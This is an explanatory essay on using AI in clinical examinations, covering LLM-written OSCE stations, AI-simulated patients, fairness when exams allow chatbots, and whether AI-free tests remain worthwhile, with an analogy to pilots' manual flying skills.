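Three ten-minute examination stations for 150 students would take 75 hours of examiners' time, plus actors, rooms and the work of writing the cases. In *Large language model-generated versus teacher-written objective structured clinical examination stations*, Szychowiak, Wong-So and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the writing by asking GPT-4o for complete stations. Seven experts judged whether each station was good enough to use. Expert opinion is a sensible first check, but it can't show whether a station separates competent students from the rest.

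Simulated patients can also save money. In the Council of Deans of Health's *Principles for use of GEN AI appendix* (2026), staff at Aston University describe giving pharmacy students a week of triaging AI-simulated patients, which they could not have offered to so many students in real practice. Aston has since extended the system to medicine and nursing, partly because of its low cost. However, a simulated patient that only talks would not suit the sepsis stations, because candidates have to see that the man is breathing fast.

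Cheaper assessment formats may be less fair. Lodge, Bearman and colleagues warn that universities may return to timed, supervised examinations because they are familiar, and that this could worsen existing inequities. A strict ban on AI could also take away dictation or reading software that a disabled student uses at work, so schools need to specify which functions they are banning.

When an examination allows AI, students who pay for a better chatbot at home may have had more practice, so everyone should get time with the examination's version beforehand. The same model can also answer the same case differently, so one candidate might get better advice than another. A school could reduce this variation by fixing the model's version and settings. Candidates would still ask different questions, but the station is partly a test of what they ask.

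An employer also could not assume that two graduates who had both passed an error-detection station had met the same standard. According to *Ten tips for utilizing AI to generate high quality OSCE stations*, clinical examinations vary widely in how long stations last, how schools use examiners and how they set the pass mark.

### Do AI-free tests measure an obsolete way of working?

If clinicians will always have AI, a test without it may reward skills they no longer need. Sketchy cites a survey of 300 health professions students, all of whom used AI chatbots. Doctors do not have to prove that they can manage without X-rays, and practising unaided diagnosis takes time away from learning to use better tools.

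According to Sketchy, Liu's team reply that earlier tools changed clinicians' mental work without removing it. A doctor still needs expertise to interpret a CT scan, whereas an AI model can now propose the diagnosis and the treatment. This explains why AI could prevent trainees from learning to diagnose, but not whether they will still need that skill.

The better reason for AI-free tests is that clinicians need their own knowledge to check the AI's output. The three tests could help check whether this is true. If students who do well unaided also catch more planted errors, the unaided test measures something clinicians need even when the software is on. If the two results are unrelated, the argument for AI-free tests would rest mainly on clinicians having to work when the software fails or in hospitals that don't have it.

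The objection is right about some content, since a doctor who can look up a rare drug interaction doesn't need to recite it in an examination. AI-free tests should concentrate on what a clinician has to do before there is time to consult anything, such as recognising that the man after prostate surgery is dangerously ill, and on the knowledge needed to recognise a wrong suggestion.

Supporters of AI-free practice often point to airline pilots, who sometimes switch off the autopilot and fly by hand to keep up their skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when conditions allow. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They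 had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

If the same is true in medicine, programmes should worry more about trainees' reasoning than about their manual skills. But these pilots had qualified long before the test, so the study provides no evidence about people who learn with automation from the start. It also didn't compare pilots who had regular manual practice with similar pilots who had none. A medical school therefore can't use it to determine how many AI-free sessions its students need, or whether such sessions would work.
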